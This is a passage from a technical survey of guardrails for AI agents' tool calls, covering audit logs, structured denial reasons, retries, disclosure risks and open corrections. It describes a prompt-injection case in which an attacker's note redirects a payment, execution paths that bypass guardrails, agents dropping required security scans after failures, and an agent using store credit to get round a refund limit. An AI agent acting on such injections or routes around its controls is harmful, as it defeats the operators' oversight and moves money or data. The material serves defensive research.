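An investigator needs a log of both the proposed call and the executed call to see that a guardrail changed the amount of a refund. Suppose the guardrail silently lowers a refund from 450 to 200, and the customer complains about the missing 250. If the shop logged only the proposed call, the log shows a request for 450, and the payment service appears to have made a mistake. If the shop logged only the executed call, the log shows a request for 200, and the model appears to have chosen the wrong amount.

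Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, use the term *repudiation* for this kind of uncertainty, in which the operator can't establish which call or decision caused a failure. Their software for running agents separates the actions a model proposes from those the surrounding program authorises. It also records structured events and keeps traces that a developer can replay.

A useful record of the refund would contain at least the following:

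| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed call | refund(order 1182, amount 450) |
| Executed call | refund(order 1182, amount 200) |
| Rule | refund limit, version 3: at most 200 per order |
| Author of the change | `refund_cap` guardrail, installed by the shop's administrator |
| Checks and approvals | final amount check passed on 200; no human approval |
| Outcome | payment service paid 200 |

If several rewriters changed the call, the record should list each step, such as 450 → 460 → 200, with the rule and author for each. A human reviewer's edit should be recorded the same way, under the employee's name. ai-tool-guard records every approval and edit with the time, the policy that matched and full copies of the arguments. The framework should fill in the author itself, as OpenClaw does for approval requests, because a malicious plugin could give a false name.

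The rule needs a version number because the shop may change the limit before anyone investigates. Claude Code triggers an event when settings or skill files change, and Anthropic shows how to append each change to an audit log. An investigator could then tell which hooks were in force on the day of the refund. Sankar and colleagues also store the facts behind each past decision, so later tool output can't replace them.

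Logging both the proposed and the executed call creates a privacy problem. When a redactor removes a card number from an email, the proposed call still contains the number, so a complete log would store it. The log would also store any payment key that a guardrail added to the executed call. The framework can replace such values in the log with tokens and keep the table that links tokens to values in a separate system with tighter access. The log still shows which argument changed, where and why.

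#### Comparing the log with what happened

A guardrail's log covers only the actions that reach the guardrail. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and examine which of those paths eight arrangements of controls can check. To test a control, they compare its decision records with the activity recorded by the operating system's kernel, the core program that manages files, processes and network connections. They then classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented.

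They conclude that five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement except one that works in the kernel. One such path is a background process that keeps running after the tool call returns. If the agent starts a script that sends an email an hour later, a guardrail on tool calls can log the command that started the script but not the email. The standard test covers only four of the paths, so several of these conclusions rest on analysis of the designs.

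After a shell command, Claude Code may give a hook some information about such side effects by passing it a list of the project files that changed. Anthropic warns that the list can miss changes or include changes made by another program, and recommends using it to find files to review, not to enforce a policy.

Kernel records show that a program opened a connection, but Toyoda and colleagues note that they don't contain the data sent over it. The records could confirm that the agent contacted the payment service, but not whether it requested 450 or 200. To verify the amount in the log, the shop would have to compare it with the payment service's statement.

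## What should a denial say, and does it help the agent recover?

When a guardrail blocks a refund, the agent reads only the refusal placed in the transcript, not the audit record that can show an investigator which rule stopped the call. A *bare denial* states only that the call did not run. A *structured denial reason* also explains which rule the call broke and how to satisfy it. *Recovery* means that the agent completes the user's task within the policy after a denial.

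### The parts of a structured reason

A structured reason can have six parts. The table fills them in for the refund of 450 on order 1182.

| Part | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|
| Failed rule | refund limit, version 3: an agent may refund at most 200 per order on its own authority |
| Offending argument | `amount` |
| Observed value | 450 |
| Permitted values | above 0 and up to 200, because the shop has refunded nothing on this order yet |
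| What would satisfy the rule | a lower amount, or staff approval through request_approval(order 1182, amount 450) |
| Can a retry succeed? | not with the same call; yes, after either of those steps |

Stating the observed value is useful because the guardrail may have received an amount other than the 450 the model wrote, for example if a rewriter had already changed it. Many rules also depend on stored data that the model may not have looked up, such as whether an order has shipped.

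The guardrail has to work out the permitted values from current data. If the shop had already refunded 150 on the order, only 50 would remain, and an agent told "at most 200" would propose another call that fails.

The last part distinguishes a call that broke a rule from a failure in the guardrail itself. If the guardrail refused a call because it couldn't reach the order database, lowering the amount wouldn't help, but waiting a minute might. LeanGuard, the guardrail built by Sankar and colleagues, lists such evaluation errors separately from failed rules. In their main experiment, LeanGuard blocked 1,702 calls, 72 of them because the software around the policy mishandled the precision of prices.

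LeanGuard's feedback combines a formal record with a plain-language hint. The record lists the failed rules' identifiers, any evaluation errors and the supporting evidence. The hint turns this into advice, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. The policy determines the record, but LeanGuard's proofs don't cover the hint's wording, so a badly written hint could give the agent wrong advice even when the decision is correct.

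### The refund after a denial

With the structured reason, the refund could continue like this:

1. The model proposes refund(order 1182, amount 450).
2. The guardrail denies the call, and the payment tool receives nothing. The framework adds the reason to the transcript in place of a result.
3. The model tells the customer that it can refund 200 now or ask a colleague to approve the full 450. The customer chooses the full amount.
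4. The model calls request_approval(order 1182, amount 450), and a staff member approves it.
5. The model proposes the original refund again. The guardrail finds an approval for exactly these arguments and allows the call.
6. The model tells the customer that the shop has refunded 450, which is true.

No money moves until step 5, and the model has that information at each step. If the guardrail had silently rewritten the call, the model would have reported a refund of 450 when the shop had paid 200.

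A bare denial at step 3 gives the model no reason for the failure. The payment service might be down, the order number might be wrong, or the agent might lack permission to make refunds. Repeating the call would make sense if the service were down, but would otherwise waste a turn. The model might also try 449, or tell the customer to come back tomorrow.

The approval route in step 4 exists only because the shop gave the agent a tool for it. Without that tool, the reason should include an instruction to hand the conversation to a member of staff. If the shop never refunds more than 200, even with approval, the reason should state that too, so the model doesn't promise a review that cannot change the outcome.

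### LeanGuard with and without feedback

Sankar and colleagues compared feedback with bare denials on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agent answers questions and uses tools to change orders, bookings and phone plans, while a second language model plays the customer. The agent must follow a written policy, and the researchers translated the parts that a tool guardrail can enforce into 45 formal rules.

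Five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks once under each of three conditions. In the first, no guardrail checked the calls. In the second, LeanGuard blocked forbidden calls with a bare denial, and in the third, it also returned feedback.

| | Bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran within policy | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
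| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks solved | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The agents wasted fewer calls when denials included feedback. For example, the 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions after bare denials, or almost two attempts per action. With feedback, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions.

With feedback, the share of denied actions that agents recovered also rose, from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02), but more than 90% of denied actions still never ran.

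This measure of recovery counts only denied actions that the agent later carries out after meeting the missing requirement, so it is narrower than task completion. An agent that instead passed a customer's claim to staff might resolve the complaint without adding to the count.

#### Did the agents solve more tasks?

Task success rose from 68.9% with bare denials to 70.9% with feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Without a guardrail, the agents solved 72.7% of tasks. Success was significantly lower than that with bare denials, but not with feedback.

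| Model | Recovered actions, bare denial → feedback | Tasks solved, bare denial → feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 5 → 5 | 41.4% → 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8 → 13 | 66.9% → 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 → 12 | 79.5% → 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 → 8 | 80.9% → 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 → 10 | 75.9% → 71.2% |

Recovered actions and solved tasks didn't always increase together. The largest model more than tripled its recoveries but solved fewer tasks, while the smallest solved more tasks without recovering any more actions.

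Sankar and colleagues attribute the largest model's loss to chance, because the simulated customer may behave differently each time. This model solved 43 tasks only with bare denials and 30 only with feedback. In 35 of those 43 tasks, the agent in the feedback condition never received a denial, so the feedback could not have caused the failure. Among tasks where at least one condition produced a denial, bare denials led by only 13 to 9.

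Chance could also account for some of the gains. Going by the percentages, the five models together solved about 28 more tasks with feedback, but the number of solved tasks that included a recovered action rose by only 10, from 25 to 35. The other 18 or so may be luck, or feedback may have helped in ways not included in the recovery count, such as getting an agent to abandon a hopeless call sooner.

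#### Denials that better wording cannot fix

Sankar and colleagues also sorted the 1,613 policy denials from both guarded conditions by what the agent would have needed to do next.

| What was needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action had already happened | 191 |
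| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In the last two groups, which make up 21% of the denials, no retry could succeed. The best denial reason for these would be an instruction to stop trying and explain the situation to the customer. The 534 denials in the first row came mostly from phone-company agents that tried to use tools on the customer's own phone.

Only 252 denials were like the refund, where a different value could satisfy the rule. These are also the only denials for which a guardrail could compute a corrected call itself.

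One rule allowed only one modification per shop order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. It blocked 158 calls, and the agent could not undo the first modification. This may partly explain why feedback made little difference in the shop tasks, where success was 65.3% with bare denials, 66.0% with feedback and 73.9% without a guardrail. In the airline and phone-company tasks, feedback raised success by about 3 points over bare denials.

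### When the denied call came from an attack

When an agent proposes a call only because of a prompt injection, the denial should make it drop the call. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund 1,500 dollars to Bob. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note in which an attacker, Eve, poses as Alice and tells it to send the money to Eve. The agent then proposes a transfer to Eve.

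Their guardrail, MetaPermit, has a language model answer five fixed questions about each call, including whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the arguments fit the request. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. Here the recipient doesn't fit the request, so MetaPermit denies the call and returns a reason. It tells the agent to continue only with calls the original request needs, and can name the unsupported recipient. The agent then pays Bob.

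Nothing would make the payment to Eve acceptable, so the denial can't say how to satisfy the rule, as it can for the refund limit. It should remind the agent of the user's task instead. For a third kind of denial, in which the request is ambiguous and the action is risky, MetaPermit has the agent ask the user what they meant.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of these reasons with one model, MiniMax-M2.7. They used 70 cases that had triggered denials, two from each of 35 combinations of task type and attack. The agent ran each case with the full reason, with the generic message "Tool call denied", and with a silent denial.

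| | Structured reason | Generic message | Silent denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task completed, all 70 runs | 60.0% | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Attack succeeded, all 70 runs | 0% | 0% | 2.9% |
| User's task completed, runs with a denial | 50.0% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| At least two denials, runs with a denial | 56.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% |

The first two rows cover all 70 runs. The last two cover only runs in which MetaPermit denied a call, and the number of those runs varied, so the groups being compared contain somewhat different cases. The recovery percentages come from 13 of 40 runs with the generic message and 15 of 43 with silent denials.

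The structured reason did best on every measure except attack success, where it tied with the generic message. Over all 70 cases, the agent completed 42 tasks with the structured reason, 37 with the generic message and 35 with silent denials. But Ma and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, and the five-task gap between the structured reason and the generic message could easily be due to chance.

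The generic message did little better than silence, and recovery after it was slightly lower. This suggests that the content of the reason is what helps, since just telling the agent about the denial made little difference. The agent attempted four to five further calls on average in all three conditions, so the structured reason didn't help simply by prompting more attempts.

The 2.9% of attacks that succeeded with silent denials amounts to two cases, and they may not be real successes. In the paper's main experiment, the benchmark counted six successful attacks against MetaPermit with the same model. Ma and colleagues inspected all six and found that no harmful call had run and that the attacker's text appeared only in the model's private reasoning, where the model had recognised and rejected it.

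### Which part of the message helps?

The experiments with LeanGuard and MetaPermit compare whole messages, so they can't show which part of a message made the difference. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested the parts separately, using text adventure games, in which a player types commands such as "go east" to reach a goal, instead of security rules. In each game, the model submitted a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran the plan and rejected it at the first invalid command. The model had four attempts in total.

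Ray and Goyal compared four ways of reporting a rejected command, across 50 games and two small models. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the program rejected the second command.

| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 | 8 |
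| Position of the failed command and its text, in labelled fields | 18 | 9 |
| Position, text and permitted commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| Position, text and permitted commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Listing the permitted commands produced most of the gain. With the same labelled fields but no list, the larger model won 18 games instead of 36. The models won almost the same number of games with labelled fields as with prose, but needed somewhat fewer attempts with the fields. A developer might still prefer labelled fields because other software can read them, for instance to count how often each rule fails.

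Extra attempts didn't make up for missing information. On a subset of 15 games, the larger model won 4 with the original error message whether it had four attempts or eight. With the full feedback, it won 11 with four attempts and 12 with eight.

The study concerns the repair of rejected outputs, and security denials differ from those rejections in at least two ways. One is that the game's list of permitted commands often points towards the solution. In the chest example, the list included "take spork from type 4 chest", and the model won with that command on its next attempt. In the refund example, "up to 200" covers every amount the agent may pay, but to get the customer 450 the agent has to request staff approval.

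The game also has nothing to protect, but a guardrail that lists everything it permits may help an attacker who can read the reply or whose injected text is steering the agent.

A guardrail can't always produce such a list. A shop can list the payment methods on an order, but not every acceptable email to a customer. Ray and Goyal limited their list to 12 commands and didn't test longer lists. For an email, the guardrail could instead describe the fault, such as a recipient outside the company, and state which recipients the policy allows.

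### Blocked actions with larger models

Larger models appear to handle blocked calls well, although the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the denial message. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail called FORGE. It records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, and checks the action against rules written in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns structured feedback to the agent.

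Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted every shop and airline task in τ²-bench four times with FORGE and four times without it. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the shop tasks, though Gemini did slightly worse in both.

The most relevant results come from the combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one action, 33 for the airline and 72 for the shop.

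| Change with FORGE, where it blocked an action | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | +31.1 points | +8.3 points |
| Tasks solved in all four attempts | +45.5 points | +18.1 points |

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE against having no guardrail, but not against a bare denial. Without FORGE, an agent that wrongly cancels a booking changes the airline's records, and it may fail the task for that reason alone. Blocking the cancellation could therefore account for much of the gain, whatever the message contains. The results do show that these agents could often finish the task after a refusal.

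A second experiment shows recovery more directly. MALADE is a system of several agents that assesses whether a type of drug is associated with a health problem. Palumbo and colleagues required an agent to register for approval before it could read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, the sequence was:

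1. The agent requests a drug label.
2. FORGE blocks the request and returns feedback.
3. The agent calls the registration tool and obtains approval.
4. The agent requests the label again, and FORGE allows it.

The system gave the right answer in all 15 trials, as it had without FORGE. Average running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, and average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, mainly because of the blocked requests and retries.

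These conditions favour recovery, since the agent already had the tool that could satisfy the rule. Even so, FORGE blocked 40 requests over the 15 trials, because approval applied to a single session. Each time one agent handed work to another, a new session began and the second agent needed its own approval, so explaining one denial didn't prevent the next. Telling every agent about the registration rule at the start might have avoided many of these denials.

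### Showing the agent the policy in advance

Sapien, a guardrail by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows the agent its policy before the agent starts work. A language model writes a new policy for each task, based only on the user's request and the tool descriptions. The policy specifies which tools the agent may call, in what order and with which arguments. For "Pay my Acme invoice", it would require the agent to read the list of invoices first and then pay Acme an amount that appears on the list.

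If the agent proposes a call outside the policy, Sapien returns a message that identifies the argument, the check it failed and the source code of that check. For a payment of 500 to Acme, the agent could read code that compares the payment with the invoice amounts and see that 500 isn't one of them. The agent gets the exact rule but has to work out the permitted values itself.

Tiffany and colleagues expect the denial message to help in two situations. The message can return the agent to the user's task after a prompt injection has misled it. It can also help when an overly strict policy blocks one legitimate way of doing the task but allows another.

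The agents completed almost as many tasks under these policies as without them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, four models each completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks. On a sample of 20 longer tasks from Toolathlon, another benchmark, the same models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the policies, the advance notice and the denial messages.

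Some of the failures show that even an exact reason may not help the agent recover. In one case, the user asked for the "London Luxury Hotel", and the generated check looked for that name, but the hotel database stored it as "London Luxury". An agent that used the stored name would get a denial that accurately described the failed check. If it then used the longer name to pass the check, the booking tool might not find the hotel. The agent can't fix the policy, so the useful next step would be to ask a person. Sapien instead returns the denial to the agent, to avoid burdening the user with every blocked call.

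### Why the measured effects differ

Three of the five studies compare different messages. In all three, agents did better overall when the message contained more useful information, but the size of the effect varied widely.

| Study | Models | Type of rule | Message compared with | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | five, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters | business policy | bare denial | 70.9% against 68.9% |
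| Ma and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.7 | whether the call serves the user's request | generic denial | 60.0% against 52.9% |
| Ray and Goyal | two, with 8 and 14 billion parameters | valid commands in a game | original error message | 72% against 28%, and 58% against 16% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | three large commercial models | business policy | no guardrail | effect of the message not separated |
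| Tiffany and colleagues | four commercial models | policy written for each task | no policy | effect of the message not separated |

The results most likely vary because the agent could meet the missing condition more often in some experiments than in others. In the games, the model could replace an invalid command with one from the list, and it could use the feedback after every failed plan. In the LeanGuard experiment, many tasks never triggered a denial and a fifth of the denials had no remedy, so even a perfect message could have changed the outcome of only some tasks.

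The effect of model size is less clear. The smallest Qwen model repeated a denied call 22% of the time with or without feedback, which suggests that it made little use of the reason. But recoveries didn't rise steadily with size, since the 9-billion-parameter model recovered one fewer action with feedback than without it. The large models tested with FORGE finished many tasks after a block, but the tests didn't include a bare denial for comparison, so the models might have worked out the right next step from the denial alone.

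The value of feedback may also depend on whether the agent already knows the policy. In τ²-bench, the agent's instructions include the business policy, so after a bare denial it can reread the policy and look for the rule it broke. Feedback mainly saves it that search. An agent that has never seen the policy can't do this, so a structured reason could help it more than the LeanGuard results suggest.

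None of these comparisons tests the sixth part of the reason, which states whether a retry can succeed. A direct test would give agents the same denials with and without that part and count the repeated calls. It should include denials with no remedy, because telling the agent to stop matters most in those cases.

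## When does a denial reason mislead the agent or reveal too much?

Telling an agent to stop is useful when nothing could make its call acceptable. If the problem is temporary, the same instruction can make the agent abandon a task it could have finished a few seconds later.

### Advice that ends the task too early

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested recovery advice on agents working in GitLab, a web application where programming teams store files and track problems, called issues. Each agent had to read some files, look through the existing issues, create one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the text for the issue and the report, so the agents only had to carry out the steps.

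Gupta made the tools fail in several ways. The most important here were *rate limits*, in which a service temporarily rejects requests because it has received too many. These were tool faults rather than policy denials, since no rule forbade the agent from creating the issue and the limits lasted only one or five seconds.

If an agent tried to finish with a step missing, a supervising program could give it one more turn. The agent then received one of two messages:

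- **Neutral:** take one more turn, and keep or revise the answer.
- **Guided:** a list of the unfinished steps, the name of the verification tool, and warnings not to repeat a completed write or get around a denied permission. The message ended: "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

A run counts as a success in the table only if the agent produced the right issue and report, followed the required steps and returned a valid final answer. The last column compares runs with the same task, fault and agent framework.

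| Model | Successes, neutral | Successes, guided | Effect of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 142 of 216 | 124 of 216 | −8.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 104 of 212 | 101 of 210 | 0.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 of 200 | 73 of 198 | +1.1 points |

Runs with unknown outcomes leave the comparisons for the two GPT-4.1 models inconclusive. With GPT-4o mini, the neutral agent succeeded and the guided one failed in 20 pairs, while the reverse happened in only two. All 20 involved a rate limit. In each, the guided agent read the message and then called none of the six tools still available. It honestly reported that the rate limit had left the task incomplete, but it could have waited a few seconds and tried again.

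The closing instruction to report an incomplete task is a plausible cause. But the guided message was also longer, gave no waiting time and didn't name the tools for the unfinished writes, and Gupta cautions that the experiment can't isolate which part made the agents stop. A small follow-up with GPT-4o mini tried different versions on 12 rate-limit cases each:

| Version | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|
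| Neutral message | 12 |
| Guided message | 9 |
| Guided, without the closing instruction | 11 |
| Guided, with the names of the tools still needed | 11 |
| Guided, with both changes | 12 |
| Automatic retry by the program | 12 |

Differences this small could be due to chance. One of the three cases that improved when Gupta removed the closing instruction didn't involve a message. The last row suggests that ordinary code could handle short faults by waiting and repeating the call, so that the model never has to interpret the error.

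The main result is uncertain too, because the nine tasks were variants of three scenarios. A test that treats all nine tasks as independent gives p = 0.016 for GPT-4o mini. Treating only the three scenarios as independent gives p = 0.25, the lowest value that test can produce with three groups. However, a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, showed a similar pattern in a separate experiment. Guidance did worse in 17 pairs, all from bursts of server errors, and better in none.

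Advice can also help if it contains facts the agent lacks. In a later experiment, Gupta's revised guidance listed which writes had gone through, including some that the agent had never received confirmation for. GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs with this guidance, and in 142 with neutral feedback.

A refund limit doesn't expire after five seconds, so these results don't transfer directly to policy denials. But a denial reason can also make an agent stop too early if it doesn't specify what to stop doing. "This refund is blocked. Stop and report the problem" could lead the agent to abandon the whole complaint. "Do not repeat this call. You can refund up to 200 or request approval for 450" rules out only the call that cannot succeed.

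*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses two message templates. If the agent's plan needs changing, the message lists the tools the agent has already used and suggests considering a different one. If the guardrail has judged the whole task harmful, the message forbids further tool calls and asks for a plain-text explanation. As long as the guardrail classifies tasks correctly, the agent is told to stop only when the task should end.

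### When the alternative is unsafe

An agent that keeps going after a denial may do something worse. Suppose the shop's agent can also issue store credit, but the limit of 200 applies only to the refund tool. After the guardrail denies a refund of 450, the agent might issue 450 in store credit instead. This complies with the denial but still gives away more than the shop intended.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents respond when a security step fails. In its example, an agent must scan a report for sensitive information and check its authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent could still deliver the report by using another scanner or by skipping the scan, but only using another scanner protects the data.

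Seven models attempted 12 tasks involving files, uploads and database queries. When the researchers made the security service fail, agents dropped a required protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs. With faults injected at random, they did so in 9 of 247. The agents still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a test that measured only task completion would have counted those 39 as successes. Unprotected actions also occurred in 84 of 251 runs without any injected fault.

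Telling the agent about the problem didn't reliably prevent this. In a second experiment, agents continued with unprotected operations in 68 runs even though a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

#### Blocking with and without guidance

Ma, Li and colleagues then tested a guardrail called ARGUS, which blocks an action until the action's security conditions are met. Four models attempted the 12 tasks in three setups: no guardrail, blocking with a generic message, and blocking with guidance on how to continue safely. The agents had the same tools in all three. In half of the 864 runs, the first three calls to the main security service failed.

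All 97 unprotected actions occurred without the guardrail. Neither form of blocking let one through in 576 planned runs, which is what a correctly working gate should achieve. The guidance affected how often agents finished the task when the service failed:

- GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance.
- DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.
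- DeepSeek V4 Pro already completed nearly all its tasks with blocking alone.
- Qwen Plus improved by a smaller amount.

The confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's improvement extends to zero, so only DeepSeek Flash shows a clear gain. Without the guardrail, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks but kept the protections in only 7. Blocking therefore lowered the number of finished tasks partly by preventing completions that should not have counted.

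#### Why every retry needs a full check

ARGUS attaches its conditions to what an action does, not to the tool that performs it. Any upload needs a valid scan, whichever tool the agent chooses. The shop could likewise apply its limit to all money and credit paid out on an order.

Like a repaired call, the alternative needs its own check when the agent tries it, even if the guardrail suggested it. Ma, Li and colleagues give several reasons why a plan that was safe in advance may no longer be safe, or why a similar plan may never have been:

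- **Order:** copying a file before editing it preserves the original, but copying it afterwards doesn't.
- **Changed data:** if the agent edits a file after the scan, the scan no longer covers its contents.
- **Changed arguments:** in one test, raising a payment's fee from 20 to 21 invalidated its approval, although 21 was still within the permitted limit.
- **Changed authority:** someone may withdraw the agent's permission between planning and execution.

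Scripted tests, with no model choosing the actions, covered the last problem. In 112 cases, the final operation relied on permission that had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm. A version of ARGUS that rechecked permission immediately before each operation rejected all 112, while a version that didn't recheck rejected none. When ARGUS rejects an action, it reports which conditions are missing so the agent can look for another route.

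### How many retries?

An agent may never propose an acceptable call, even with clear reasons and full checks. In Strands Agents, a guardrail can review the model's response and send feedback that makes the model try again. Strands sets no limit on these retries and leaves the developer to make sure the loop ends. The suggested method is to count the attempts and switch from guidance to a denial after repeated failures.

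One of the sample guardrails denies every tool call after the tenth and gives the reason "Rate limit exceeded". But its counter never resets, so an agent that waited and tried again would get the same denial. A better reason would be "This session has used its ten tool calls. Report what is finished." The sample also counts successful calls, so it could interrupt a long task even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

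If Claude Code keeps proposing blocked actions, it eventually asks the user for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a commentator's notes on the feature, puts the threshold at three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. According to the notes, approving a prompted action resets the counts, and repeated blocks end the session if Claude Code is running without an interactive terminal.

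A limit can also be too low. In one set of Gupta's tasks, one write depended on the result of another. The server rejected the first three writes, and the supervising program allowed only three attempts at the same call, so it would have refused the fourth attempt that the intended route needed. But the limit wasn't what stopped the agents. After Gupta raised it to four, the GPT model still gave up after two rejections in 11 of 12 runs with the fault.

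A developer could set two limits on policy denials. The first would cap identical calls that fail for the same reason, and would reset when something relevant changes, such as a staff member approving the refund. The second would cap all denials in a session, to catch an agent that tries to refund 450, then 449, then 448. When the agent reaches either limit, the framework could pass the task and the denied calls to a person.

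### What a denial gives away

Chinaei (2026) argues in *Causality Laundering* that a denial can reveal something about protected data or rules even though the blocked tool returns nothing. Chinaei's defence records each denial as information the agent has received.

The ARM guardrail records which tool results may have influenced each later call. It also records denials and links each one to the next call the agent proposes. Because ARM can't observe what the model inferred from the denial, it treats that next call as influenced by the denial and blocks it.

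ARM's rule would interfere with the recovery that a good denial reason is meant to allow. After the shop's guardrail denies a refund of 450, the agent should call request_approval(order 1182, amount 450) next, but the rule would block that call too. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can block harmless calls and miss influence that appears several calls later. The evaluation covers three hand-built attacks and doesn't measure how often ARM blocks legitimate work.

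The shop could narrow the rule by checking where the next call sends information. The guardrail could allow a request for approval, since it goes to staff who already know the refund policy. It could require a person's approval for an email to an outside address soon after a denial.

#### Leaving protected values out

The shop can also reduce what a denial reveals by giving the agent less detail. Suppose a fraud rule sends a refund to staff if the customer has reported more than two broken orders in 60 days. The guardrail could give either of these reasons:

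- **Full:** "Denied by fraud rule 7. This customer has reported 3 broken orders in 60 days, and the limit is 2. Staff approval is required."
- **Discreet:** "This refund needs staff approval. Changing the amount will not help. Use request_approval(order 1182, amount 450)."

The discreet version omits the customer's history and the fraud limit but still includes the agent's next step and whether another amount could work, so in this case the agent loses little that it needs.

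Some harmless-looking details can reveal protected information. If an agent asks for an order that its customer isn't allowed to see, the guardrail can return the same message it uses for an order that doesn't exist: "No order with this number is available to this customer." If another guardrail has inserted a payment key, a denial should name the `key` argument without repeating its value. Supporting evidence, which Sankar and colleagues include in their feedback, needs the same care if it comes from protected records.

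The choice is harder when the permitted value is secret. Suppose the shop reviews any refund above 120 for a new customer but doesn't publish that figure. Telling the agent "up to 120" would let it offer a partial refund immediately, but the agent could also tell the customer the figure, and the customer could keep later claims just below it. If the shop withholds the figure, the agent has to send the claim to staff or guess at an acceptable amount. The extra staff work is probably worth it for a fraud threshold, but withholding a limit that the shop already publishes would only make the agent less useful.

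#### Who gets the full reason?

A model may repeat anything it reads, especially if a prompt injection is steering it, so the safest default is to give it only details that the people it writes to are also allowed to know.

| Recipient | What to include for the fraud rule |
|---|---|
| Model | staff approval is required, a different amount won't help, and which tool to use |
| Customer | a member of staff will review the refund |
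| Staff reviewer | the rule, the customer's recent claims and the proposed refund |
| Audit log | the full reason, the rule's version, the proposed call and the evidence |

A programmer running an agent on their own files may own both the data and the rules, and if so can see the full reason. In the shop, the user is the customer, so the full reason should go to staff and the log instead. Chinaei's guardrail logs the arguments, the reason and the result of each check, and links the entries so that later changes can be detected.

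A random reference number in the discreet reason would let staff find the full entry without revealing the rule to the agent. The reason should also include a statement that the shop doesn't disclose why it reviews a refund. Otherwise, a model told only that the refund needs approval may invent an explanation when the customer asks.

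## Can a guardrail correct a call openly, and when should it?

If the shop's guardrail can tell the agent that the refund limit is 200, it can also write the corrected call, refund(order 1182, amount 200). The guardrail has three alternatives to running that call silently. It can run the call and report the change, propose the call to the model, or only explain the fault and let the model write a new call.

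### Three open corrections

| | Who writes the executed call | When the tool runs | What the model reads first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed rewrite | the guardrail | at once | the result, with a note on the change |
| Proposed correction | the guardrail drafts it and the model sends it | after the model has sent it | a refusal with a corrected call |
| Criticism | the model | after the model has revised the call | a refusal that describes the fault |

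A disclosed rewrite pays the customer 200 before the model reads about the change, so the model can only explain the payment. A proposed correction comes before any payment, so the model can still send the guardrail's version, ask staff to approve 450, or ask the customer which they prefer. Criticism leaves the same choices open, but the model has to work out the new call from the description.

Current frameworks support all three to some degree. A Claude Code hook can attach a note to a call it has changed. In auto mode, Claude Code may require the model to propose the hook's changed version itself before running it. The "guide" decision in Strands Agents returns criticism.

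*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guardrail that proposes corrections. Its SafeFix component has 37 rules, each pairing a text pattern with code that writes a safer alternative. If an agent proposes `chmod 777 /var/www`, which lets every user of the machine add and delete files in a website's folder, SafeFix suggests `chmod 755 /var/www`, which lets only the owner do so. For a command that prints a secret key, it suggests one that only checks whether the key is set. These suggestions never change the guardrail's verdict, so a blocked command stays blocked.

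That restraint is sensible because a suggestion can be wrong, and an agent or a person can turn it down. If the website saves visitors' uploads to the folder under a different account, `chmod 755` breaks the uploads. Another SafeFix rule covers commands that download a script and run it immediately. The suggested replacement saves the script, prints it and then runs it, all in one line, so nobody has time to read it first.

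A model may also accept a suggestion without considering the alternatives. The customer would then get the same 200 as after a rewrite, one model turn later. But the transcript would be accurate, because the model wrote the call that the tool received. The usual checks and approvals would also apply to that call.

### How LeanGuard searches for a repair

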